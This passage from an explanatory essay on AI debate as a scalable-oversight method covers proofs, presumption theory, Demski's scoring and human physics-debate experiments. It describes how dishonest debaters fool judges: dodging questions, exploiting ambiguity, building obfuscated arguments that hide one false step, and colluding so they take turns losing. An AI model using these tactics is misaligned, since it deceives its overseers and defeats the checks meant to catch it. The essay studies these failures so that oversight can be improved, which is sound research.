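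The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level. If ρ is 4 and the argument has five levels, B follows the error all the way down in at least one debate in 1,024. About 4,700 repetitions would catch a false claim 99% of the time. This is a lot of work, but checking everything would mean deciding about 9.5 billion final claims if each claim splits into 99 subclaims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better for the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box, which answers questions but can't be inspected. Earlier work on prover-estimator debate covered the same kinds of argument, but guaranteed good results only on average over many questions. The new guarantee holds for every question, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

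These protocols shift the burden from one participant to another. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could settle the same five-level argument with a single human judgement, but the honest debater would have to work through all 9.5 billion final claims to find the error. Under their own protocol, B does far less work, but people have to decide thousands of final claims, and A may not use arguments that are too sensitive to error.

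B also needs little knowledge under this protocol. It has to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so in principle a simple program with a random number generator could take its place. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without an opponent. They object that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of which is truthful. They show that a judge can check a single untrusted system if its answer is robust, meaning it would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong.

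Suppose an answer would stay the same even if 1% of the judgements were wrong. If that answer is false, A must have misreported more than 1% of the judgements, and 500 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of missing all the misreported ones. A might also have asked people the wrong questions, especially when later questions depend on earlier answers. To prevent this, Chen, Kalai and Xi have A start by sending the judge checksums, which are short summaries of its records, and then prove that the questions and answers match them.

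This method would fail on the ledger. One false entry changes the total, and 500 random checks would have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a single false entry in a million. B can find it every time by adding up the entries. An opponent is therefore most useful when a small error changes the answer and the opponent can locate it. When the answer is robust and the judge has good reason to believe it is, the judge can replace trust in B with random checks.

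### Why a few bits can carry a lot of trust

A judge who reads only 23 bits of a debate still takes much more than that on trust. Twenty of those bits name a gate, which B chose, and the other three let the judge check it. The judge accepts the outputs of the remaining 999,999 gates because B did not point to any of them. A judge who read all million outputs would spend far more time but take much less on trust. Query complexity measures the judge's time, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed it to, and not how much the judge assumes. Likewise, in the dispute about functors, the final inference is easy, but its three premises are claims about mathematics that the judge accepts because both debaters do.

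The judge also accepts on trust that the procedure answers the question. In the caffeine example, the plan might overlook the many studies that went unpublished because they found no effect. Every step could then be correct and the conclusion still wrong, leaving B no false step to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly deal with this by letting A propose the plan and justify it in writing, so that B can challenge the justification. People then have to judge whether the plan is sound, which may be much harder than judging whether one study has a flaw.

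The proofs also treat the oracle's answers as correct. Suppose 75% of people would find a flaw in a study that is actually sound. An honest A has to report 75%, and the debate will probably exclude the study. If B objects, the judge asks people, finds that about 75% see a flaw, and rules for A. The protocol has worked as designed, because it aims to reproduce what people would conclude if they checked every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that human judgement is fallible, and they leave open whether their results hold when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

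Much therefore depends on whether people can check the small steps correctly. Irving and colleagues think that once judges are good enough, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can settle, and that experiments are needed to show whether people are that good. Without such evidence, the theorems establish that a judge needs to check very little, but not that a human judge would check it correctly.

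### Ending in an experiment

A debate can end in evidence instead of an opinion. The oracle in doubly-efficient debate can also return search results or sensor readings, and a debater can make its case depend on a test that the judge carries out. Such a test deals with the two-ledgers problem because its result can differ between the two worlds even if the debaters say the same things in both.

Suppose an inventor has a sealed box that supposedly produces electricity for ever. A argues that it works, B argues that it can't, and the judge knows no physics. A plugs in a lamp, which lights up, and the judge is impressed. B can point out that this only shows the box produces some electricity. B's main argument is that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the judge doesn't understand this, so B breaks it into three claims: nothing can create energy, electricity is a form of energy, and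 the box has no endless supply of energy inside it. If all three are true, the box cannot produce electricity for ever. A therefore has to reject at least one of them, and the debate continues with that one.

If A says that the box has an endless supply, B can answer that it contains an ordinary battery and propose a test. A good rechargeable battery stores roughly 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so a 10-kilogram box could run a 100-watt lamp for about 25 hours. B predicts that the lamp will go out by then, and A predicts that it will stay on. The judge only has to leave the lamp on and check it two days later.

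A could instead deny the law that energy can't be created. B can describe experiments that support the law, and the judge can repeat one of them, but no list of failed machines covers every machine that somebody might build. A sceptic can object that inferring a general law from a few experiments takes concepts such as energy and entropy, which this judge doesn't have. Defenders of debate reply that the judge only has to decide the disputed claim, such as how one experiment will turn out, and doesn't have to understand the other claims. This reply is sound as long as A concedes that the experiments support the law. If A disputes this too, the debate has to end with the judge's opinion about how much evidence is enough, and no further experiment can replace that opinion.

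The lamp test is also more conclusive if the lamp goes out than if it stays lit. If the lamp goes out, the box has failed. If it is still lit after a month, B loses because its prediction was wrong, but B could still be right about perpetual motion, since the box might contain a radioactive power source that would eventually run down. B should therefore choose its predictions carefully. Even when the lamp goes out, the judge has to assume that the bulb did not blow. The judge can test this by fitting a new bulb, but then has to assume that the new bulb works.

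## The view that a premise may stand until someone challenges it

The judge in the lamp test could also suspect the new bulb, then the socket and the wiring. Most people would stop after the first replacement because nobody has given them a reason to suspect anything else. Debater A, who predicted that the lamp would stay lit, would also want to point out any fault in the new bulb. Some people generalise from cases like this and hold that a premise needs no proof as long as an opponent who could expose a flaw in it, and would gain by doing so, does not challenge it.

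### Presumption and the burden of proof

The side with the burden of proof must produce evidence or lose. A presumption puts that burden on whoever disputes a claim, and the claim stands until they meet it. The best-known example is the presumption of innocence in criminal trials. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) begins its survey with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote a textbook of rhetoric. Whately insisted that a presumption is not a "preponderance of probability" in favour of a claim. A jury can presume that a defendant is innocent without believing that most defendants are.

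The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made presumption central to a theory of knowledge. His book *Dialectics: A Controversy-Oriented Approach to the Theory of Knowledge* (1977) treats inquiry as a kind of formal dispute, and in it he argues that rational controversy needs some way to end. As Godden and Walton explain, Rescher distinguishes two burdens. Whoever puts forward a thesis has to support it. Once either side has produced weighty evidence, the other has to reply or let that evidence stand, and this duty to reply can pass back and forth. Among rival claims, Rescher gives the presumption to the most plausible, usually the one that fits the normal course of things.

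In the ledger dispute, A meets the first burden by giving subtotals, and B must then dispute one of them. If the judge can't open the ledger and A produces an invoice, the judge can presume the invoice is genuine, because most invoices are. To challenge that presumption, B needs specific evidence, such as an invoice number that is out of sequence.

Walton's own theory adds that if one side puts forward a premise and the other doesn't reject it at the time, both are committed to it for the rest of the discussion. Either can withdraw later, but only for a good reason, such as new evidence, and only after the first side has had enough time to use the premise. Under this rule, B couldn't concede the first half of the ledger, lose the argument about the second half, and then dispute the first half simply because it had lost.

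### Who has to justify a doubt

Robert Brandom and Michael Williams use the same idea against Agrippa's trilemma. Heyndels (2019), in *A Regress of Justification?*, sets out Brandom's version from *Making It Explicit* (1994). On this view, the endless series of reasons starts only if a critic may ask "why?" without giving a reason for asking. Brandom treats a challenge as a claim that may itself need defending. Someone who says they have ten fingers is entitled to say so until another person can raise a legitimate question about it. Brandom extends this to steps of inference, which people may treat as correct until there is reason to suspect them. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise would therefore have to give Achilles a reason for refusing to draw the conclusion.

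Williams compares two legal systems, one that treats the accused as guilty until proved innocent and one that does the opposite. He thinks sceptics apply the first system to beliefs, while people in everyday life follow the second. Under the second, a person may hold a belief unless there is an appropriate "defeater", such as evidence that the belief is false or that the person formed it in an unreliable way.

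One of several objections that Cìntora (2011) makes in *Brief commentary on Michael Williams' Criticism of Agrippan Scepticism* uses an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Half the volunteers in a drug trial take a pill that inverts the colours they see, and half take a placebo. A volunteer looks at a wall that seems red. She has no evidence that she took the real pill, yet she shouldn't conclude that the wall is red. Cìntora infers that a premise needs more than a lack of evidence against it. Williams could fairly reply that a 50% chance of having taken the real pill is already a specific reason for doubt.

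Cìntora also points out that a community of creationists could protect its beliefs by dismissing every awkward challenge as unreasonable. This is a problem for debate because someone, normally the judge, has to decide which challenges deserve an answer. The judge may dismiss a good objection because it sounds far-fetched.

His strongest objection is that passing the burden of proof to an opponent does nothing to justify the claim. The comparison with courts supports him, because an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. Courts presume innocence partly because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and a judge who wants to know the total of a ledger has no similar reason to favour one answer.

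Debates still need some such rule to finish. Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, argues that courts adopt presumptions because they can't wait for conclusive proof, whereas philosophers can wait as long as they like. Rhode classified 110 philosophy articles, found that 95% of them aim to persuade an opponent, and concluded that philosophers have to support any claim an opponent questions. Rhode isn't worried about critics who question everything, since few people do. AI debate is more like a trial than a philosophy journal in both respects, because developers need verdicts in time to train on them and a debater loses nothing by asking "why?" forever.

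### A dialogue with no outside premises

In one kind of debate, the opponent supplies every premise. The German logician Paul Lorenzen devised dialogue games of this kind in the late 1950s. A proponent defends a statement and an opponent attacks it, under these rules:

- To attack "X and Y", a player picks one of the two parts, and the other player has to assert it.
- To attack "if X then Y", a player asserts X, and the other player has to assert Y or attack X.
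- The proponent may assert an elementary statement, one without words like "and" or "if", only after the opponent has asserted it. Nobody can attack such a statement.
- A player with no move left loses.

Suppose the proponent claims "if p and (if p then q), then q". Here p could be "entry 731,204 records £400" and q could be "the total is £48,210,300". The game goes as follows:

1. The proponent asserts the whole statement.
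2. The opponent attacks it by asserting the "if" part, "p and (if p then q)". The proponent now owes q, but can't assert it because the opponent hasn't.
3. The proponent attacks what the opponent has just asserted, and asks for its first part.
4. The opponent asserts p.
5. The proponent asks for the second part.
6. The opponent asserts "if p then q".
7. The proponent attacks this by asserting p, which the opponent asserted in step 4.
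8. The opponent has to assert q.
9. The proponent asserts q, which it has owed since step 2. The opponent has nothing left to attack and loses.

The proponent never needed a fact that the opponent hadn't already asserted. The game also handles the Tortoise, because a player who grants p and "if p then q" but refuses to assert q in step 8 has no other move and loses. But both players have to accept the rules before they start.

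But the proponent has proved only a logical truth, which holds whatever p and q are. The opponent asserted p in step 4 because the proponent's claim began with "if", and didn't have to believe p to do so. If the proponent had claimed only that the ledger totals £48,210,300, it couldn't have made even the first move. Lorenzen also described games about matters of fact, in which the players defend elementary statements by a method they have agreed on, such as a calculation. For a ledger, that method would be to open it and read the entry.

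### Arguments that attack one another

In a 1995 paper, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a more general way to work out which arguments in a dispute are acceptable. He drew each argument as a point and each attack as an arrow, and ignored what the arguments were about. The most cautious set of acceptable arguments is called the grounded set. To find it, one accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

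Let argument a be that the ledger totals £48,219,300, because A added it up and got that figure. Let argument b be that it totals £48,210,300, because B added it up and got that figure. The two arguments attack each other, so there is no unattacked argument to start from. The grounded set is therefore empty, and the question stays open.

Now A adds argument c, that B's copy of the ledger is missing a page, which attacks b. The judge accepts c because nothing attacks it, and so rejects b. Since b was the only argument attacking a, the judge accepts a too, and the grounded set is {a, c}.

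The method has settled the dispute wrongly if B's copy is complete. B could reply with argument d, a page count that shows nothing missing. The grounded set would then be {d}, with a and b undecided again. But if B doesn't think to count the pages, A's false total stands. A stopping point in one of Dung's graphs is an argument that nobody has attacked so far, and one more argument can overturn everything that depended on it. The method also doesn't check whether the arrows are correct. If the missing page was blank, c is no objection to b, and the judge has to notice that.

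In a chain where each argument attacks the one before, the last argument stands, and so does every second argument counting back from it. Each new reply reverses the result, so whoever speaks last wins. If the chain never ends, every argument is attacked, so the grounded set is empty.

### Demski's version of debate

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, applies similar reasoning to AI debate in his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Many defences of debate rely on "factored cognition", the hypothesis that hard questions break down into questions people can answer. Demski wanted a defence that doesn't need it. His main assumption is that if an argument is bad, somebody can explain what is wrong with it. He calls such an explanation a defeater. Some apparent defeaters are themselves bad arguments, so they have defeaters too. Demski adapted the main assumption from Stuart Armstrong's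 conjecture that if a possible future would violate people's values, someone could explain to them how. In support, he asks what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could describe.

The judge in his debates scores each turn as it comes, assuming that nothing will defeat it. A debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive objection to the previous argument, and its opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing scores 0.

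In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill they have found. The first AI system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The judge finds this convincing, so the second system gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The judge is convinced again, the second system concedes, and both finish on −1.

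The scoring is unequal because Demski wants a beaten debater to concede. Suppose a lie will convince the judge, the opponent will refute it if given another turn, and there is a 10% chance that the debate ends first. The liar gains 1 point for the lie. If the penalty for being refuted were also 1 point, the liar would lose 0.9 points on average, for a net gain of 0.1. With a penalty of 2 points, it loses 1.8 on average, for a net loss of 0.8, so it does better to concede.

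#### What the judge takes on faith

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, discussed the proposal with Demski in the comments and tried to show that it fits factored cognition after all. To check an answer, the human judge could ask what the best objection to it is and whether that objection works, then ask for the best objection to that objection, and so on. Shah noted that the judge can assess whether each objection works but has to "take on faith" the debaters' claim to have found the best one.

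Demski asked how a person could verify that. Shah answered that it is true if both debaters play as well as possible. That is a reasonable assumption in a theorem, but it gives a judge no way to tell whether two particular debaters are playing that well. A judge who accepts an unchallenged premise therefore also accepts the premise that somebody competent looked for a challenge.

Surviving every challenge is also different from being true. Demski imagines asking what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If the answer is fish but no evidence of it remains, a debater who says "fish" can offer no argument and will lose. Shah replied that the honest answer in that case is "nobody can know", and that a debater who gives it can challenge the opponent to do better. That seems right, but the judge has to take the opponent's failure as a sign that there was no evidence to find.

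### The debater who argues for ever

An opponent can also object too much. Demski worried that a losing debater might keep producing convincing but dishonest replies in the hope of having the last word. In his example, an honest debater says that 2 + 2 = 4 and breaks this down into smaller sums. The dishonest debater disputes none of them, but argues that 2 + 3 = 6 and that 3 is one more than 2, so 2 + 2 must be one less than 6, which is 5. Asked which of the honest debater's steps is wrong, it says it doesn't know and that the mistake may lie deep in a huge argument. The dishonest debater can support each of its own false sums with another, so a debate that moves on to them may never reach the contradiction.

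Designers can deal with this case by making debaters respond to each other's specific claims, as the ledger debate does. Shah suggested that a debate could also follow both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the resources.

A judge who finds some reply to every argument convincing is much harder to deal with. Shah argued that no scoring rule could then make honesty the only stable strategy, because honest and dishonest arguments would look the same to the debaters if each had a reply that works. He concluded that at least some honest arguments must have no convincing dishonest reply. Demski accepted this argument and added a note to his essay conceding that he had given little reason to prefer his unequal scoring. He preferred to assume that convincing dishonest replies may always exist but are harder to find in training than honest ones.

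Demski's assumption requires less of human judges, which is an advantage because it may well be possible to fool them about anything with the right words. But it is a claim about what happens in training, so an argument about the rules of the debate can't establish it. It may also stop being true as debaters improve.

### When a concession is evidence

Whately separated the question of who must speak from the question of what is likely, and an argument for relying on concessions has to connect the two. Fred Kauffeld, whose theory Godden and Walton discuss, offers a way to do this. On his account, we presume something when we accept it because we think some person would have made it true rather than risk criticism, punishment or regret. By the same reasoning, a judge can treat B's silence as evidence.

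Godden and Walton object with the example of a soldier who has a duty to raise the flag at dawn but often oversleeps. People are entitled to expect him to raise it, in the sense that he ought to, but they would be foolish to bet that he will. Likewise, a judge needs to know how often B actually objects when a claim is false.

Suppose the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a subtotal is false, and B never objects to a true one. If B objects to 99% of false subtotals, its silence lowers the chance of an error to about 0.1%. If B objects to only half, the chance falls to 5.3%, and if B never objects, it stays at 10%. B's silence is good evidence only if B knew about the flaw, stood to gain by exposing it, and was not colluding with A. The half of the ledger that B concedes in the first round, where A gives a subtotal of £24,100,000, shows how each condition can fail.

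**B may not know about the flaw.** Suppose entry 212,118 records £1,300, but both debaters work from a scan in which a smudge makes it look like £7,300. The true total of the first half is £24,094,000, but B adds up the entries as scanned, gets £24,100,000 and sincerely concedes. Shared mistakes like this are more likely when both debaters are copies of one model. The judge could estimate how often B notices errors by planting some false subtotals and counting its objections, but this would only measure how well B finds the kinds of error the judge thought to plant. B may also know that a subtotal is wrong but be unable to find the false entry, as in an obfuscated argument.

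**B may gain nothing by exposing a false premise.** Suppose A has understated the first half by £9,000, which exactly offsets the £9,000 it added to the second. B needs only one false figure to win, so it concedes the first half, traces the error in the second half to entry 731,204, and wins. B's concession is therefore not evidence that the first subtotal is correct, and the company should not copy that subtotal into its tax return just because neither debater disputed it.

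A word limit has a similar effect. If B has only 150 words, as in the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, it will use them on the objection most likely to persuade the judge, so its silence about other premises is little evidence that they are sound.

Scoring rules can also give a debater reason to stay silent. Under Demski's rules, suppose B has found an error in the first half and is sure to convince the judge, but A has a 60% chance of refuting the objection dishonestly. B gains 1 point by speaking and expects to lose 1.2, so it concedes. Demski estimates that B should speak only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as A is to refute it dishonestly. In the outcome he hopes for, debaters concede at the first opportunity because everyone is honest, but debaters who feared losing points would do the same, and the judge couldn't easily tell the difference.

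Demski also quotes a warning from Kovařík about penalising both debaters when a debate ends inconclusively. A debater might notice a fatal flaw that is hard to explain, and see that raising it would improve its chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. It would raise the flaw if confusion led to a draw, but might not if confusion made both debaters lose. Purely zero-sum rewards avoid this trade-off, which is a good reason to keep them even though they give a beaten debater no incentive to stop.

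B may be colluding with A. Suppose the only false entry is in the first half and B knows this. B disputes the second half anyway, narrows the dispute to a true entry and loses. In a later debate, A deliberately loses to B in the same way. Each wins about half the time, and neither has to defend a difficult position. The judge cannot distinguish this from a debate in which A told the truth and B did its best.

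## The view that a debate should end undecided when the false step cannot be found

A debater can be honest, diligent and certain that an argument is wrong, and still be unable to say where the mistake is. The judge then learns little from the debater's silence about any particular step. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they tested debate with people as debaters and judges. One response is that the judge should not have to name a winner.

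### Debating physics puzzles

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. In each debate, one debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means available. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because a small improvement on guessing wouldn't have shown that honesty had a clear advantage.

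The first debates were free-form exchanges of messages of up to 350 characters, and the judges were online workers who tended to rush. Replacing them with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate still didn't make the judgments reliable. The dishonest debater often dodged questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side pretended not to understand the question and asked one of its own.

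Barnes and colleagues therefore divided the debate into rounds. Each debater made two to four claims in at most 250 characters and objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection then became the topic of the next round, and the judge decided the debate based on the last round. This made dodging harder, but the dishonest debater could exploit ambiguity. One such debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement increases, but the total may not, so the water may not spill. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning helped defend the step under attack.

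Cross-examination largely fixed this, because the questions are answered by a copy of the opponent from an earlier round, which doesn't know which step is now under attack. If the copy says it means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it means the ice and air together, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so human debaters replayed the debate from the earlier round when an answer surprised their opponent.

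Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe fixes for several other tactics. Because a debater could mislead by combining true statements, they let the opponent dispute which answer those statements favoured. To discourage debaters from stalling by returning to the same question, they deducted a few points for choosing where the debate went next. To ensure that judges were attentive but knew less physics than the debaters, they accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

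### Arguments that are wrong somewhere

None of these rules helps an honest debater who doesn't know where the mistake is. Barnes met this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted water farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. The dishonest side had no secret knowledge, since she was arguing both sides.

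This was an obfuscated argument, and Barnes and Christiano believe they could construct one for every physics question they studied. They also give a general recipe for constructing them. Suppose a coin is hidden in a locked box, and debater A wants to defend a false claim, F. A states "the coin shows heads" and "if the coin shows heads, then F", which together imply F.

If the coin shows heads, the second statement is false. If it shows tails, the first is false and the second counts as true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Debater B knows that F is false, so B knows that exactly one statement is false but can't tell which. A can use more hidden coins to split each statement in two, so that only one of the four resulting statements is false. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of 1,024 statements is false.

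Judges would be suspicious of hidden coins, so in practice A chooses subclaims that sound relevant, are probably true if A's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Barnes compared debate to a search in which one debater looks for a flaw in the other's tree of questions and answers. When the argument is obfuscated, the searcher has no idea which branch to follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, warns that natural designs for splitting up questions run into this problem. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by making A write out the whole argument, which is practical only for shorter arguments.

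### A thousand steps at 99.9%

An argument with 1,000 necessary steps, each 99.9% likely to be true, is only about 37% likely to be sound if errors in different steps are independent.

But the errors may not be independent. If exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false and B has no idea which, each step is still 99.9% likely to be true, yet the argument is certainly unsound. If instead all the steps depend on one measurement, so that they are either all true or all false, the argument is 99.9% likely to be sound. A 99.9% estimate for each step is therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 99.9% that the argument is sound.

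Barnes and Christiano tried to capture this by having debaters estimate the probability that each step is true, assuming the earlier ones are. If exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false, B would give the first step 99.9%, the second-last step 50% and the last step 0%. This lets B express its view accurately, but the judge still has no way to check it, because almost any step the judge looks at will be true.

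If B guesses where to look, it finds the false step once in 1,000 debates on average. The judge would need about 4,600 debates to have a 99% chance of seeing B find it at least once, which is more work than checking all 1,000 steps. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if developers can do that much checking, they might as well have the debaters write out their arguments in full and check everything. Otherwise, a judge can trust only arguments that are short or that remain sound despite a few errors.

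### Why the judge can't simply reject long arguments

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics puzzles, each had about 30 claims before it was half expanded. The honest and dishonest estimates for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano consider that unreasonable to expect.

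A dishonest B can exploit this by saying that a sound argument must contain a mistake that B can't locate, which is exactly what an honest B would say about an obfuscated argument. One of Barnes and Christiano's examples concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors on today's computers in a reasonable time. The honest debater can prove that the test works, but the dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some value X, and none between X and its square root. One of these claims is false, and an opponent that could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number.

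This case is relatively easy, because the honest debater may be able to persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. A similar claim is harder to make persuasive in physics. In the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's post, a reader suggested holding a second debate about whether A's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may have only a feeling, after seeing many problems, that this approach makes things messy. Experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. This is a serious difficulty for debate, which is supposed to help judges use knowledge they don't have.

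*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents a safety case that depends partly on a solution to obfuscated arguments.

### Suspending judgement

Sextus Empiricus recommended suspending judgement about an argument that nobody present can refute, as he did whenever opposing arguments seemed equally strong. He observed that before the founder of a philosophical school was born, the school's argument had not yet occurred to anyone, even if it was sound. An argument on the other side may likewise exist today without having occurred to anyone, so it would be premature to agree just because nobody has an answer.

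This fits the example of the two pipes well. A judge who hears the argument from Bernoulli's principle, and hears B say that it must be wrong somewhere, has no good reason to accept it. A judge who suspends judgement also makes no claim about whether anyone can answer the question. Sextus criticised philosophers who concluded that nobody can know the answer, and he described sceptics as people who keep looking.

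Sextus's advice, however, applies to every argument, including a correct proof. A Pyrrhonist would accept this, but a developer who followed it would never get a verdict. An undecided outcome is useful only if the judge reaches it in some debates and not in others.

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Anthropic and New York University researchers proposed a less demanding rule, under which a debate may go undecided if neither side gives the judge a complete and convincing argument. They meant this to reduce the damage from obfuscated arguments, because the judge would not have to choose between two unclear cases. The judge would also consider the whole exchange instead of one final claim. They accepted that some questions would then take a lot of resources to settle and that others might be impossible to settle.

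The experiments in the update did not test this rule, because the judge always chose between two answers. But the training included a milder version. Each debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge leaned towards its answer, so a judge that leaned neither way rewarded neither side.

If a rule requires a convincing argument, the judge still has to decide what is convincing, and obfuscated arguments convince people. In the pipes example, every step the judge could follow seemed right. Under a better rule, an argument would fail when neither debater can locate its errors, however convincing the judge finds it.

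### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to do this. In earlier designs, B had to point to a false step. In this one, A, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and B, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. A then has to find a wrong estimate.

Suppose A claims that the ledger totals £48,210,300. Everyone agrees to accept the figure if at least three of four records match it: the bank statement, the auditor's report, the tax return and the owner's notebook. The judge has time to look at only one of them. The debate goes as follows:

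1. A states its answer, and B states the probability that it is right. A computer makes a random draw with that probability, and A earns a small reward if the draw comes out in its favour.
2. A says whether B's estimate is too low, too high or about right. A then divides its claim into four subclaims, one for each record.
3. B assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
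4. These probabilities imply a new estimate for the main claim. If A said the first estimate was too low and the new one is higher, A gains on average in proportion to the difference. If the new one is lower, A loses.
5. A picks a subclaim whose estimate it disputes. In a longer debate, A would now divide this subclaim and return to step 2.
6. The judge decides the last subclaim directly. A gains or loses according to how far B's estimate was from the judge's answer, and whether A named the right direction.

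B loses whatever A gains, and the stakes rise each round. In this example, A can earn up to 0.25 in step 1, 0.5 in step 4 and 1 in step 6.

If the total is right and B honestly gives it 100%, A earns 0.25. If B lies and gives it 20%, A earns only 0.05 on average in step 1, and says that the estimate is too low. B can stay consistent by claiming there is an 80% chance that two of the records don't match, with every pair equally likely. This makes B's estimate that any given record matches 60%. A picks the tax return, the judge sees that it matches, and A gains 0.4. If B instead tells the truth about the records, its estimate for the main claim rises from 20% to 100%, and A gains 0.4 in step 4. Either way A ends up with 0.45, so B has lost 0.2 by lying.

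#### When A hides the false step

Suppose A makes an argument like the one with 1,024 statements, exactly one of them false. A divides the statements into two halves, and B, which knows only that one statement is false, gives each half a 50% chance of being entirely true. A picks a half and divides it again, and B gives each quarter a 75% chance. After ten rounds one statement is left, and B's estimate for it is 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. B's estimates are all consistent with one another, so A hasn't gained anything yet.

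The judge then checks the last statement. If A said that B's estimate was too low, A gains 1/1,024 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 in the other, so A's average gain is zero. The same is true if A said the estimate was too high. B has therefore stopped A from benefiting from a false argument, even though B never found the false statement. This improves on earlier designs, in which B would have lost almost every time.

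### What the theorem promises

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that an honest A can always earn a certain minimum reward, even if B has unlimited computing power, as long as A can give the correct answer to every subclaim in its argument and the argument is stable.

They measure stability with the same ρ as Li and colleagues. An error in the estimates for the subclaims can grow at most ρ times in the conclusion. In the example with four records, two records would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If B's estimate for each record is off by ten percentage points, its estimate for the total can be off by at most 20, so ρ is 2. If all four records had to match, the total could be off by 40 points, and ρ would be 4. For an argument with 1,000 steps that must all be true, ρ is 1,000. B could then deny a true conclusion altogether while being wrong by only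 a tenth of a percentage point on each step.

The honest A's minimum reward is 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of times A divides a claim. In the ledger example, ρ is 2 and d is 1, so the minimum is 1/4. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, the minimum is 1/4,096.

The second result is that B can prevent a dishonest A from earning as much. If A answers 70% of questions correctly, B can hold A's average reward to 70% of the honest minimum, plus a small margin that B can shrink with more computation. This result doesn't depend on either condition. An honest A can therefore lose its reward if its argument is unstable, but a dishonest A can't use an unstable argument to exceed this limit.

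Together these results imply that A will almost always answer correctly if both debaters end up playing well enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that A settles on a strategy first and B then finds a good response. They suggest imitating this order in training by updating B several times for every update to A.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, had a mistake in its main theorem. It defined stability in terms of the probability of each subclaim given others, when it should have used the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found and corrected the error. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) had also reported that anyone with enough independent evidence for a claim can construct a stable argument for it. The revised paper omits that result.

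#### How demanding the conditions are

When ρ is 4 and d is 5, the theorem guarantees that A answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if each condition fails on at most one question in about 410,000. The limit is this strict because A's guaranteed reward is so small that a few large losses on other questions could cancel it.

The upper bound on B's work also grows quickly with q, the number of subclaims in each division, because it contains a factor of 2 to the power of 3q. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 134 million for nine. For 99 published studies considered all at once, it has 90 digits. Stable arguments often combine many pieces of evidence, so it can be hard to keep both the argument stable and the bound low. A more efficient B may exist, since this is only an upper bound.

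Another limitation is that the proof shows a suitable B exists without giving a practical way to build it. The proof constructs B's strategy by repeatedly comparing B's estimates with the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure because finding those answers would take too much computation. Training would have to find B instead. Brown-Cohen and Irving think the protocol as written may be too restrictive for practical training, and suggest using its main ideas more flexibly.

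B must also know roughly what A knows. A reader asked what happens if A knows where the flaw is and B doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have similar knowledge and computing power, so it doesn't cover that case.

### True answers that the debate turns away

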